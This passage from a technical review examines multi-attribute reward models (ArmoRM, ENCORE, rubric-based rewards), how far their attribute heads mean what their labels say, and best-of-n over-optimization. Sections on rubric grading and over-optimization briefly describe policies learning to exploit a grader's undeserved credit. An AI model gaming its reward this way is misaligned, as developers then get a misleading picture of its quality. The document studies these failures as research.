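Without a verbosity penalty, B scores 0.04 higher than A. B's verbosity score is 0.50 higher, so a penalty weight of 0.2 lowers B's total by 0.10 more than A's and puts A ahead by 0.06. The order flips at a penalty weight of 0.04 / 0.50 = 0.08.

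Whether A should win depends on why B scored higher for helpfulness. The penalty corrects an error if the helpfulness head overrates long responses, but it takes away credit B deserved if the extra detail was useful. The correlation is the same in both cases, so setting it to zero removes both good and bad reasons for preferring detail.

Zero correlation on UltraFeedback also guarantees less than it seems to:

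- The right penalty may differ by type of prompt. Suppose that helpfulness rises by 0.3 per unit of verbosity for stories and by 0.1 for factual questions. A penalty of 0.2 may give zero correlation overall, yet it is too small for stories and too large for factual questions. For the same reason, a correlation pooled over all prompts can be zero while the correlation among responses to one prompt is not.
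- Another policy may write differently. The penalties fit the responses of the models that UltraFeedback sampled, and a newer policy may add length in ways that affect the attribute scores more or less.
- The combined score can still favour verbosity. If the weights were fixed and the team had used Pearson correlation, zero for every attribute would guarantee zero for the weighted sum. With rank correlations, or with weights that change from prompt to prompt, this no longer follows.
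- The correction uses a predicted verbosity score, not the number of words. Where the verbosity head is wrong, so is the correction.

### ArmoRM on the benchmarks

The table breaks down ArmoRM's RewardBench score of June 2024 by category, next to that of the Bradley-Terry model it was built on.

| RewardBench category | Bradley-Terry model | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 99.4 | 96.9 |
| Chat Hard | 65.1 | 76.8 |
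| Safety | 87.8 | 92.2 |
| Reasoning | 86.4 | 97.3 |
| Older preference datasets | 74.9 | 74.3 |
| Overall | 83.6 | 89.0 |

ArmoRM's overall score was impressive for an 8-billion-parameter model. GPT-4 Turbo scored 84.2 as a judge, and NVIDIA's 340-billion-parameter reward model scored 89.3. Most of the improvement came from Chat Hard and Reasoning, but the ArmoRM paper reports no results with fixed weights or without the verbosity penalty, so it's unclear which part of the design helped. GPT-4 chose which response counted as correct for some Chat Hard prompts. Wang and colleagues note in the HelpSteer3-Preference paper that this favours reward models trained on GPT-4's preferences. GPT-4's ratings make up a large part of ArmoRM's training data.

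*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that ArmoRM had fallen to 24th on the RewardBench leaderboard by September 2025. Researchers still study it, partly because its attributes are visible. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) tests it and four other reward models for social bias. ArmoRM scores 66.5 on the harder RewardBench 2, according to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which introduces a family of single-score models trained on very large sets of preference pairs.

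| Reward model | Size | What it outputs | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArmoRM | 8B | Attribute scores, then one score | 66.5 |
| Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1) | 8B | One score | 73.1 |
| URM (Llama 3.1) | 8B | Attribute scores, then one score | 73.9 |
| Skywork-Reward (Gemma 2) | 27B | One score | 75.8 |
| QRM (Gemma 2) | 27B | Attribute scores, then one score | 76.7 |
| LMUnit | 72B | A judgement against written criteria | 82.1 |
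| Skywork-Reward-V2 (Llama 3.1) | 8B | One score | 84.1 |

URM and QRM, which are newer multi-attribute models, each score less than a point above a single-score model of the same size and family. Better data made a much larger difference. The two Skywork models based on Llama 3.1 both output a single score, but the newer one was trained on 26 million curated pairs instead of about 80,000, and it scores 11 points higher. An experimental version with still more data reaches 86.5. On this evidence, attribute scores add little accuracy, so the argument for using them has to be based on what they let people see and change.

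RM-Bench, another benchmark, gives some indication of how well ArmoRM's verbosity penalty works. It tests whether a reward model still scores the correct answer higher when the style of the two responses changes. ArmoRM is right 80.4% of the time when style favours the correct answer but only 55.8% of the time when it favours the wrong one, which is not far above chance. Several models without such a penalty do worse when style favours the wrong answer, including Skywork's older 27-billion-parameter model, which drops from 88.9% to 42.1%. The penalty may help, but the comparison doesn't isolate its effect, and style still affects ArmoRM's scores.

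### Weighting by entropy

Li and colleagues propose a way to set weights without a search or a gating network. Their attributes are ten safety rules, such as avoiding stereotypes based on race or gender. They had Llama3-70B-Instruct rate the responses in about 70,000 preference pairs on every rule, then measured how often the response rated higher on each individual rule was the one people had preferred.

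Rules with more varied ratings were less accurate. The measure of variety was entropy, which is zero if a rule gives every response the same rating and highest if it uses all ratings equally often:

$$H_k = -\sum_s p_k(s) \log p_k(s)$$

where $p_k(s)$ is the share of responses to which rule $k$ gave the rating $s$. The correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on one of the two source datasets, −0.96 on the other and −0.93 on both together. Li and colleagues suggest that a rule whose ratings are spread almost evenly is close to random guessing. ENCORE therefore gives high-entropy rules less weight:

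$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

The constant $\tau$, set to 2 by default, controls how strongly entropy affects the weights. Suppose one rule gives 90% of responses the top rating and 10% the second-highest, while another uses five ratings equally often. Their entropies are 0.33 and 1.61, and if these were the only two rules, their weights would be 0.66 and 0.34. A smaller $\tau$ would widen this gap, and a very large one would make the weights nearly equal.

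The team compared several weightings of the same type of multi-head model on RewardBench's safety tasks. Two of the five tasks account for most of the differences in score between weightings. Do Not Answer contains requests that a model should refuse, and XSTest's "should respond" prompts are harmless requests that look harmful.

| Weighting | Do Not Answer | XSTest, should respond | All safety tasks |
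|---|---|---|---|
| One rule at random | 66.4 | 53.6 | 76.4 |
| Random weights | 81.6 | 65.3 | 84.2 |
| Equal weights | 79.4 | 70.4 | 85.5 |
| Gating network | 77.2 | 73.6 | 86.0 |
| ENCORE | 91.9 | 72.4 | 88.5 |

The gating network beat equal weights by only half a point. This comparison tests gating more directly than ArmoRM's own results do, although it covers only ten safety rules. ENCORE's lead comes almost entirely from Do Not Answer. With a different backbone, ENCORE scored 83.1, random weights 80.6 and equal weights 77.7. ENCORE led with both backbones, but random weights beating equal ones suggests that these scores can shift by several points for reasons unrelated to the method.

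The theory behind ENCORE is weaker than the experiments. Li and colleagues prove that Bradley-Terry training gives almost no weight to a "maximally entropic" rule, but they define such a rule as one that doesn't rate correct responses higher than incorrect ones. That makes the rule uninformative, whatever its entropy. A rule with high entropy can still be accurate. For example, a rule that gave every chosen response the top rating and every rejected one the bottom rating would have the highest possible entropy for two ratings and be 100% accurate.

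Low entropy in the ratings may be a good sign for safety rules, because most responses comply and only clear violations get a low rating. It's less likely to be a good sign for general quality. In HelpSteer2, coherence ratings were nearly all high and correctness ratings were much more spread out, so ENCORE would probably give coherence more weight. But coherence correlates far less with helpfulness (0.50) than correctness does.

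### Criteria written for each prompt

All of these methods use a fixed list of attributes, which can't cover every requirement a prompt might contain. One part of RewardBench 2 tests exact instructions, such as answering without the letter "u". Malik and colleagues report that URM scores 45.0% on this part and QRM 37.2%. A helpfulness head has to combine whether the response avoids "u" with everything else that makes it helpful, while a rubric, which is a list of criteria for one prompt, can include avoiding "u" as a separate criterion.

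Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, used rubrics to train a policy on questions about medicine and science. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, working from a reference answer, and labelled each criterion by importance. A smaller model, GPT-4o-mini, then graded the policy's responses. In the explicit version of the method, it answers yes or no for each criterion, and the reward is the weighted share that the response meets:

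$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls, which are mistakes to avoid. If a rubric has one criterion of each kind and a response misses only the important one, its reward is 2.2 / 2.9 = 0.76.

In the implicit version, the grader reads the whole rubric and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. This removes the need to choose numerical weights but hides the ones the grader applied.

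The implicit version gave the best results overall. Compared with training on a plain 1-to-10 rating from the same grader, it produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with physician-written rubrics, and up to 7% on a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as being concise and containing correct information, did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that generic criteria miss what a particular prompt requires.

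A smaller experiment shows how much of the gain comes from the reference answers. The scores are for 1,000 HealthBench prompts that the team kept out of training.

| Reward used in training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Plain rating | 23.9% |
| Rating by comparison with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

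A reference answer or a rubric alone adds about 8 points, and using both adds 12. The rubrics are therefore useful in themselves, but part of the benefit comes from showing the grader what a good answer contains. GPT-4o-mini also graded the final HealthBench responses, so a policy that had learned to exploit the grader's mistakes would have scored well on HealthBench too, though this problem doesn't affect the gain on the multiple-choice test.

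A weighted sum lets strengths make up for a serious mistake. In the four-criterion rubric above, a response that falls into the pitfall but meets every other criterion still scores 2.0 / 2.9 = 0.69. *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer questions about images, instead cancels all other credit when a pitfall is confirmed. This is safer if the grader is reliable, but a single wrong verdict can cancel the reward for a good response.

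*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) relies less on the language model grader. When a criterion has a definite answer, such as an option letter or a time, code checks the response against the known target. The language model grades only the criteria that require understanding language, such as whether a response paraphrases the reference. Rubrics can also supplement an automatic check of the final answer. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, describes rubrics that penalise faulty reasoning steps in mathematics even when the final answer is right.

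The grader's verdicts are still a proxy for quality. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares possible graders with the majority vote of a reference panel, counting when a grader marks a criterion as met although the response fails it, and when it marks a criterion as unmet although the response satisfies it. The first error is probably more harmful in training, because the policy can learn to repeat whatever earned the undeserved credit.

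### What a reader can inspect

A weighted sum lets a reader calculate exactly how much each attribute contributes to the gap between two responses' scores. In the ArmoRM-style example with a penalty of 0.2, B gains 0.07 relative to A from higher helpfulness but loses 0.03 from lower correctness and 0.10 from verbosity, which leaves A ahead by 0.06. The reader can see that verbosity decided the outcome and can adjust the penalty.

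| Method | What a reader can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | Five attribute scores and one set of weights | How the backbone arrived at each score |
| ArmoRM | Nineteen attribute scores and their weights for each prompt | Why the gating network chose those weights |
| ENCORE | Ten rule scores, their entropies and one set of weights | Whether a high-entropy rule is unreliable or just varied |
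| Rubric, explicit | Every criterion, its weight and the verdict on it | Why the grader reached each verdict |
| Rubric, implicit | Every criterion and one overall rating | The separate verdicts and how the grader combined them |

Li and colleagues' criticism that gating networks are opaque is only partly fair to ArmoRM. Its weights for any one prompt are as easy to read as ENCORE's, but they change with every prompt in a way that depends on millions of parameters.

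Visible weights can also be puzzling. In ArmoRM's model card, Wang and colleagues list the three largest weights for the prompt about synonyms of "beautiful": 0.199 for code complexity, −0.109 for verbosity and 0.079 for UltraFeedback's instruction-following. The weight for verbosity is negative because it includes the penalties from all the other attributes. But the largest weight is for code complexity, even though the prompt has nothing to do with code. The other sixteen attributes together have up to 0.72 of the weight, with no more than 0.079 each, so even a complete list doesn't give a simple reason for the ranking.

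Explicit rubrics are easier to check because a person can read a criterion such as "mentions the risk of bleeding" and look for it in the response. If the verdict is wrong, the person can tell whether the criterion was badly written or the grader misapplied it. The implicit version is harder to check this way, but it performed better in experiments by Gunjal and colleagues. The researchers describe fixed weights as easier to interpret but brittle and hard to tune, and leave the choice to the developer.

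## Whether the heads measure what their labels say

When a score breakdown attributes a ranking to correctness, that explanation is only as reliable as the correctness head. The head was trained on human ratings, and raters don't always judge each attribute separately.

### How far the ratings overlap

In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues report how closely the ratings for each attribute correlate with the ratings for helpfulness.

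| Attribute | HelpSteer | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

In HelpSteer2, correctness ratings nearly duplicate helpfulness ratings, while verbosity ratings are almost unrelated to helpfulness. Wang and colleagues suggest that newer models nearly always write coherently, so how helpful a response is depends on its factual accuracy. The annotation guidelines also create some overlap, because they describe helpfulness as an "overall quality rating" and reserve the top correctness rating for responses with no necessary details missing. A response that answers half the question should therefore lose points on both attributes, even when people rate it carefully.

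Another possible cause is the halo effect, in which a rater's overall impression influences the rating of each quality. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) traces the idea to Thorndike's 1920 work. An annotator who likes a response might give it a 4 for correctness without checking the facts. This could have happened in HelpSteer2 because each annotator rated all five attributes of a response.

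Annotators seem to have carried errors over from one attribute to another. Two people's helpfulness ratings for the same response have a kappa of 0.79, which behaves much like a correlation. If errors on helpfulness and correctness were unrelated, noise would keep the correlation between the two attributes below about 0.79 for single ratings, or 0.92 for averages of three. The actual correlation is higher than both limits. A halo effect would produce this, but so would overlooking a factual mistake, which raises both ratings.

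Research on essay marking shows how hard it is to isolate the halo. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) notes that high correlations between traits are not in themselves evidence of a halo, because good writers tend to do well on several traits. It therefore subtracts the scores that a statistical model predicts and correlates what remains. On one set of essays, this residual correlation was 0.36 and 0.47 for two human raters, and the median for language models was 0.19. On another set, the figures were 0.53 and 0.59 for people and 0.37 for models. But with a different calibration, human raters on the first set had almost no residual halo (0.00 to 0.07), so the estimate depends heavily on the statistical model.

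A language model's scores for different attributes can also become correlated just because it rates them together. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-4 score the coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance of summaries in a single output. Its coherence and consistency scores correlated at 0.979, compared with 0.315 for human scores. GPT-4 writes the scores in order, so earlier scores can influence later ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) has its language model judges assess one criterion at a time for a similar reason.

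### Why the weights explain less than they seem to

Suppose two attributes have equal variance and a correlation of ρ. One score weights them 50/50, and another weights them 90/10. The correlation between the two scores is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 + 0.5\rho}{0.82 + 0.18\rho}}$$

The table applies this to three of the HelpSteer2 correlations. The last column assumes that the ratings follow a normal distribution.

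| Attribute paired with helpfulness | Correlation with helpfulness | Correlation between the two scores | Pairs of responses ranked differently |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.943 | 0.99 | 4% |
| Coherence | 0.498 | 0.91 | 14% |
| Verbosity | 0.060 | 0.80 | 21% |

A score described as half correctness and another described as nine-tenths helpfulness would agree on which response is better in about 96% of pairs, so they would be hard to tell apart by benchmark accuracy. These correlations pool responses to all prompts, so the overlap among responses to a single prompt may be larger or smaller.

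The weights matter when a response's helpfulness and correctness scores differ. Suppose response A is persuasive but wrong, with 4 for helpfulness and 1 for correctness, and response B gets 3 for both. With equal weights, B wins by 3 to 2.5. With 90% of the weight on helpfulness, A wins by 3.7 to 3. Responses like A are rare in the ratings, so the data contain little information about how to set the weights for the cases they affect most.

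Overlapping ratings also make it harder to train distinct heads. ArmoRM's helpfulness and correctness heads use the same frozen features, so they can differ only because the two ratings differ. If the ratings have equal variance and correlation ρ, the variance of their difference is 2(1 − ρ) times that of either one. This is about 30% for the original HelpSteer, which ArmoRM was trained on, and 11% for HelpSteer2, and part of that remaining variance is noise.

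### Three meanings of "interpretable"

A developer who calls a correctness head interpretable could be making any of three claims, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The head predicts people's correctness ratings | Predictions that match ratings of responses kept out of training |
| The head responds to correctness alone | Edits that change correctness move its score, and edits that leave correctness unchanged don't |
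| The combined score is higher because the response is more correct | Making a response more or less correct changes the combined score as the explanation predicts |

A head trained on correctness ratings can predict them well even if it also responds to other qualities. If correct responses in the data tend to be fluent, a head that measures fluency will get many of the ratings right. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), models that used only the surface form of the text reproduced 55% to 67% of the labels in five public datasets, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench.

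### Whether a head predicts its own rating

The direct test is to compare a head's predictions with new human ratings. ArmoRM's model card does this for a single response, the list of synonyms for "beautiful". For HelpSteer2's reward models, Wang and colleagues chose the version with the lowest error on held-out ratings, but they report accuracy only for the combined score on RewardBench.

Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025) provide broader but less direct evidence in *Probing Preference Representations*. They froze various reward models and trained a new linear classifier on the features for each attribute. Each classifier sorted HelpSteer responses into two groups, such as those with correctness ratings of 0 to 2 and those with 3 or 4. This tests whether the features contain information about an attribute, not whether ArmoRM's released heads use it well. The last column gives the percentage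 of training examples with the more common label, and the other figures are percentages of responses sorted correctly.

| Attribute | Llama 3 8B Instruct | ArmoRM's backbone as released | ArmoRM | Skywork-Reward (Llama 3.1 8B) | More common label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 63.2 | 66.0 | 67.5 | 70.8 | 58.2 |
| Correctness | 61.8 | 69.8 | 69.8 | 72.7 | 60.4 |
| Coherence | 62.8 | 68.8 | 68.8 | 70.1 | 68.2 |
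| Complexity | 87.6 | 90.8 | 90.7 | 90.8 | 86.6 |
| Verbosity | 78.3 | 79.5 | 79.3 | 81.9 | 75.2 |

ArmoRM and its backbone have almost the same results, which is expected because the backbone is frozen. Skywork's model learned only from preference pairs, yet it does slightly better than ArmoRM on every attribute. So a reward model's features can contain information about these attributes without training on attribute ratings.

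The accuracies are less impressive than they look. On coherence, the classifier that uses ArmoRM's features is barely more accurate than always guessing the more common label would be on the training data. The test labels seem even more lopsided. Two weak reward models with different backbones both scored exactly 71.7 on helpfulness, 74.5 on correctness and 82.2 on verbosity, probably because their classifiers gave every response the same label. If so, always answering "correct" would score 74.5 on correctness, beating the classifier that uses ArmoRM's features. That classifier might still rank responses sensibly but have its cutoff in the wrong place, and these accuracies can't show whether it does.

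Huo and colleagues also found that the accuracies predicted training results. Across ten reward models they trained, accuracy on each attribute correlated above 0.8 with how often a PPO-trained policy beat its starting model on that attribute. But the models differed in size and amount of preference data, so the larger and better-trained ones may simply have been better at everything.

Some heads can't be tested this way on most prompts. For the list of synonyms, ArmoRM put the most weight on code complexity, which has no correct rating for text without code.

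### Whether a head responds to one attribute alone

Chen and colleagues set out two conditions for a valid judge that apply equally well to an attribute head. The judge's verdict must stay the same after an edit that preserves the quality being judged, and it must change after a minimal edit that alters that quality. One test of a correctness head would be to change a single date from right to wrong while keeping the length, tone and layout the same. The correctness score should fall, and the coherence score should barely change.

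Correlations between heads can't replace this test, for the same reason that they can't show whether ArmoRM's verbosity penalty is deserved.

Clean edits are difficult because a language model that rewrites a response usually changes more than it was asked to. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, therefore rewrite each response twice. To measure the effect of helpfulness, for example, they have GPT-4o make an unhelpful response helpful and then make the result unhelpful again. They compare the two rewrites with each other, rather than the first rewrite with the original. If GPT-4o corrects typos whenever it rewrites, both versions contain the corrections, so the corrections don't affect the comparison.

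The researchers tested an attribute that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel, and added typos only to the reviews that did. One of these reviews scored −7.6. The first rewrite, which started with a consonant, and the second, which started with a vowel again, both scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, while comparing the two rewrites correctly shows no effect.

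Reber and colleagues also applied the method to ArmoRM, using 5,148 HelpSteer responses. They selected samples in which helpfulness and complexity were increasingly correlated. The simple difference in reward between helpful and unhelpful responses grew with the correlation, even though the reward model stayed the same. The estimates from rewriting stayed nearly constant. An estimate of an attribute's influence based on correlated ratings can therefore change just because the sample does.

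This experiment measured ArmoRM's overall score, so it doesn't show whether any one head is selective. The same rewrites could test selectivity if researchers recorded all nineteen attribute scores. The method's main assumptions are that the rewriter's unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the reward adds to the attribute's effect. The wording of the instruction also matters, because asking for a "more helpful" response may produce different edits from asking for one with more relevant information, and so measure something different.

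### Whether the combined score depends on the stated reason

Finding an attribute in a reward model's features doesn't show that the reward depends on it. *BiasReducer* (2026), which edits reward models to make them less sensitive to chosen attributes, treats detection and dependence as separate problems. It first learns to detect an attribute, then looks for a separate direction along which to edit the scoring layer.

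ArmoRM's sum has this problem too, even though each head's contribution to the total is exact. The sum can show that the output of the "correctness" head raised the score, but not that the response's correctness raised that output.

*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested how often plausible explanations of a reward hold up. For each pair of responses, a language model named behaviours that might explain why one scored higher. The researchers added each behaviour to the lower-scoring response and removed it from the higher-scoring one. An explanation passed only if adding the behaviour raised the reward and removing it lowered the reward.

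One of the models they tested was FsfairX, the Bradley-Terry model that supplied ArmoRM's backbone. GPT-4o's explanations passed 36% of the time, compared with 21% for explanations from an older method with a fixed list of attributes. Training an explainer on the test results raised the rate to between 44% and 48%. Some failures may be due to bad rewrites, since the procedure has no second rewrite to cancel out unwanted changes, but an explanation's plausibility is still weak evidence that it is correct.

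### Inside ArmoRM and Skywork

*reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026) compared ArmoRM with the single-score Skywork model layer by layer. Each model processed 200 RewardBench pairs for helpfulness, 200 for safety, 200 for correctness and 95 for verbosity. Nadaf applied the final scoring weights to the features after each of the 32 layers to get a provisional reward at every depth. A preference counts as formed at the depth where the reward gap between the chosen and rejected responses first reaches half its final size. In the table, 0 is the start of the network and 1 is the end, and the figures after ± are standard deviations across pairs.

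| Pairs | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.90 ± 0.13 | 0.73 ± 0.26 |
| Safety | 0.90 ± 0.11 | 0.78 ± 0.22 |
| Correctness | 0.91 ± 0.11 | 0.64 ± 0.34 |
| Verbosity | 0.93 ± 0.06 | 0.68 ± 0.24 |

Preferences form late in Skywork, and earlier and less consistently in ArmoRM. The two models also differ in which parts contribute most to the reward. In Skywork, any two types of pair share at least nine of their ten largest contributors, compared with six to eight in ArmoRM. Nadaf attributes these differences to ArmoRM's multi-objective design.

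There are several reasons to doubt this:

- The analysis uses the plain average of ArmoRM's nineteen heads and leaves out the gating network, so gating can't explain the spread.
- The internal processing of ArmoRM's frozen backbone owes nothing to the attribute ratings. Comparing ArmoRM with FsfairX would isolate the effect of the heads, but Skywork differs in its starting model and training data as well.
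- ArmoRM's final gap on the correctness pairs averages only 0.02. When the final gap is close to zero, small fluctuations can decide where it first reaches half its size.

The labels in the table also describe types of pair, not heads. A result for "correctness" shows how the averaged score behaves on pairs about correctness, not how the correctness head itself behaves.

Nadaf then tested whether a component's contribution to the reward shows how important it is. For one pair of responses each on helpfulness, safety and correctness, Nadaf replaced the output of each of 64 components on the chosen response with its output on the rejected response. Replacing larger contributors did not tend to change the reward more. The average rank correlation between contribution and effect was −0.26 for Skywork and −0.03 for ArmoRM. On Skywork's helpfulness pair, the final component contributed the most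 (5.6 points), but replacing it had almost no effect, while replacing one in the first layer changed the reward by 30 points.

Nadaf argues that other components compensate when a late one is changed, but no component comes after the final one to compensate for it. The result may instead come from the software, which replaces outputs only at the positions the two responses share. If the chosen response is longer, its last token keeps its original features, and the reward depends on that token alone. Nadaf acknowledges that using only one pair of each type is a limitation. The warning that a contribution is not the same as a cause is sound, but this experiment is weak evidence for it.

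Directions derived for named concepts inside the models have the same labelling problem as the attribute heads. Nadaf derived a direction in the features for each of six concepts and measured its alignment with the reward. Confidence and hedging should be near opposites, yet both aligned positively with the reward. The alignment for confidence was 0.26 in Skywork and 0.06 in ArmoRM, and for hedging it was 0.25 and 0.08. At least one of the two directions probably reflects something other than the concept it is named after.

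## Picking the best of n responses and building preference pairs

Developers use the reward model's combined score to pick the best of several responses, which they either give to a user or pair with a lower-scoring response as training data. In both cases they are selecting for extreme scores, so a small error in the reward model can matter more than on a benchmark of ready-made pairs.

### What best-of-n does to a policy

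Best-of-n returns the highest-scoring of n responses, so only the order of the scores matters. Almost all of the computing goes into generating the responses. HelpSteer2-Preference estimates that scoring a response takes about as much computing as generating one token, while a judge that explains its choice first can need to generate hundreds of tokens.

Best-of-n leaves the policy's parameters alone but changes which responses users see. The KL divergence, the same measure that RLHF uses for its penalty, shows how large this change is. Let $u$ be the share of the policy's responses that score below a given response. That response wins if the other n − 1 draws all score lower, which has a probability of $u^{n-1}$. It could be any of the n draws, so selection makes it $n u^{n-1}$ times as likely as before. With n = 16, a response at the very top becomes 16 times as likely, and one at the median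 becomes about 2,000 times less likely. Averaging the logarithm of this ratio over the selected responses gives the divergence:

$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For n = 64, the formula gives a divergence of 3.17 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). Its derivation assumes that no two responses tie. Real policies sometimes produce the same response twice, which makes the divergence smaller, so the formula is an upper bound. For example, if a policy always gives the same reply, selection has no effect at any n.

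Quadrupling n adds at most 1.4 nats to the bound, so best-of-n stays fairly close to the original policy unless n is enormous. PPO has no such built-in limit, because each update starts from the policy the last one produced.

### Why more selection can make responses worse

As n grows, the reward of the selected response keeps rising, but its true quality can level off or fall. This is called over-optimization. Gao, Schulman and Hilton gave the classic demonstration in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large "gold" reward model in place of human judgement, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and then optimised against the smaller ones. The smaller models' rewards kept rising, while the gold reward rose, peaked and fell. For best-of-n, this formula fitted the gain in gold reward:

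$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$$

Here α reflects how fast quality improves at first, and β how fast the reward model's errors offset that improvement. (This β is unrelated to the one in the KL penalty.) The gain peaks at $d = \alpha / 2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance. A gold model makes quality easy to measure, but it can't reveal mistakes it shares with the smaller models. Zhang and colleagues' PPO experiments, which used a separate reward model to measure quality, have the same limitation.

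If reward and quality are jointly normal and positively correlated, the average quality of the selected response rises with n, though more slowly than its reward. A weak correlation is therefore not enough to make quality fall as n grows. Quality falls only if the reward model is especially inaccurate on the responses it scores highest.

Suppose a reward model scores 1% of a policy's responses above all the others, even though their quality is 2 standard deviations below average. Among the other 99%, quality and reward have a correlation of 0.5.

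| n | Chance of drawing an overrated response | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 4% | 0.42 |
| 16 | 15% | 0.45 |
| 64 | 47% | −0.33 |
| 256 | 92% | −1.74 |

The quality of the selected response peaks at around n = 10. At n = 64, nearly half of the selected responses are overrated. A test on random pairs of responses would barely reveal this problem, since only about one pair in 50 contains an overrated response.

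### How a small bias becomes a visible one

Selection also favours any feature correlated with reward, including length. Suppose that, among responses to the same prompt, reward and length are jointly normal with a correlation of 0.3. A response one standard deviation above the mean in reward is then, on average, 0.3 standard deviations above the mean in length. The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected response is on average 0.3 × 1.77 = 0.53 standard deviations longer than a random one.

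| n | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Reward of the winner | Extra length of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | +1.03 | +0.31 |
| 16 | 1.84 | +1.77 | +0.53 |
| 64 | 3.17 | +2.34 | +0.70 |
| 256 | 4.55 | +2.83 | +0.85 |

Rewards and lengths are measured in standard deviations. If responses to a prompt average 1,500 characters with a standard deviation of 400, the best of 16 responses averages about 1,710 characters. That response is longer than an independent random draw about 65% of the time.

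A correlation of 0.3 means that length accounts for only 9% of the variation in reward, which is easy to overlook. We can't tell from the calculation whether the extra length is a mistake, because longer answers to some prompts are better. The 0.3 is only an illustration, and the section on length bias covers measured correlations.

### Turning scores into preference pairs

To build training data, developers usually have the policy write several responses to each prompt, then mark the highest-scoring one as chosen and the lowest-scoring one as rejected. The large gap between the two scores makes it less likely that noise has reversed the label. However, the bias now affects both sides of the pair, since the chosen response tends to be longer than average and the rejected one shorter. With the same correlation of 0.3:

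| Responses per prompt | Gap in reward | Gap in length | Pairs where the chosen response is longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.13 | 0.34 | 60% |
| 5 | 2.33 | 0.70 | 69% |
| 10 | 3.08 | 0.92 | 75% |

DPO receives only the two responses and the label. If the chosen response is longer in three quarters of the pairs, the model can easily learn to write more.

Separate attribute ratings seem to produce slightly better pairs than a single overall rating. In *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter policy with DPO on 14 preference datasets and averaged its results over six categories, such as reasoning and truthfulness. The policy scored 61.0 with pairs based on the average of UltraFeedback's four aspect ratings, and 60.3 with pairs based on its overall rating. It scored 58.0 with 9,270 pairs from HelpSteer, which also has attribute ratings, and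 58.1 with 158,530 pairs from HH-RLHF, which records only overall preferences. The UltraFeedback comparison is stronger evidence, because HelpSteer and HH-RLHF also differ in their prompts and responses.

### The policies trained with HelpSteer2

In the HelpSteer2 paper, Wang and colleagues used one 70-billion-parameter reward model to train policies in several ways. They started with a Llama 3 70B model fine-tuned on 100,000 example conversations.

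The first DPO model trained on the 7,221 pairs from human helpfulness ratings. A second round, called iterative DPO, used the 20,000 pairs, each chosen from ten responses by the reward model's fixed weighting of helpfulness, correctness and coherence. The PPO model optimised the same weighted score directly, in up to 64 steps with 128 responses per step.

The third method, SteerLM, uses the attribute scores without combining them. The reward model rates example responses, and the policy learns to write a response given the prompt and a list of ratings. A developer can then ask for the ratings they want. Wang and colleagues asked for 4 out of 4 on helpfulness, correctness and coherence but only 2 on complexity and verbosity, because this gave better responses than asking for 4 on everything.

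The original SteerLM doesn't check that the responses match the requested ratings. SteerLM 2.0 therefore trains the policy towards a distribution that follows from Bayes' rule:

$$P(y \mid a, x) \propto P(a \mid x, y)\, P(y \mid x)$$

Here $P(y \mid x)$ is the probability that an ordinary model writes response $y$, and $P(a \mid x, y)$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that the response has the requested ratings $a$. Training again uses ten responses to each of 20,000 prompts, but it weights all ten, whereas DPO would keep only two.

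The team tested the policies on four benchmarks. In MT-Bench, GPT-4 Turbo rates answers to multi-part requests on a scale from 1 to 10. TruthfulQA tests whether the policy can tell true answers from false ones. AlpacaEval 2 measures the percentage of comparisons the policy wins against GPT-4 Turbo responses, adjusted for length. Arena-Hard measures the policy's win rate on 500 mostly technical problems.

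| Policy | MT-Bench | TruthfulQA | AlpacaEval 2 | Arena-Hard | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.96 | 0.6025 | 32.9 | 39.6 | 1,514 |
| DPO | 8.04 | 0.6321 | 30.7 | 41.8 | 1,532 |
| Iterative DPO | 8.09 | 0.6328 | 29.2 | 42.5 | 1,492 |
| PPO | 8.13 | 0.5629 | 33.2 | 39.9 | 1,497 |
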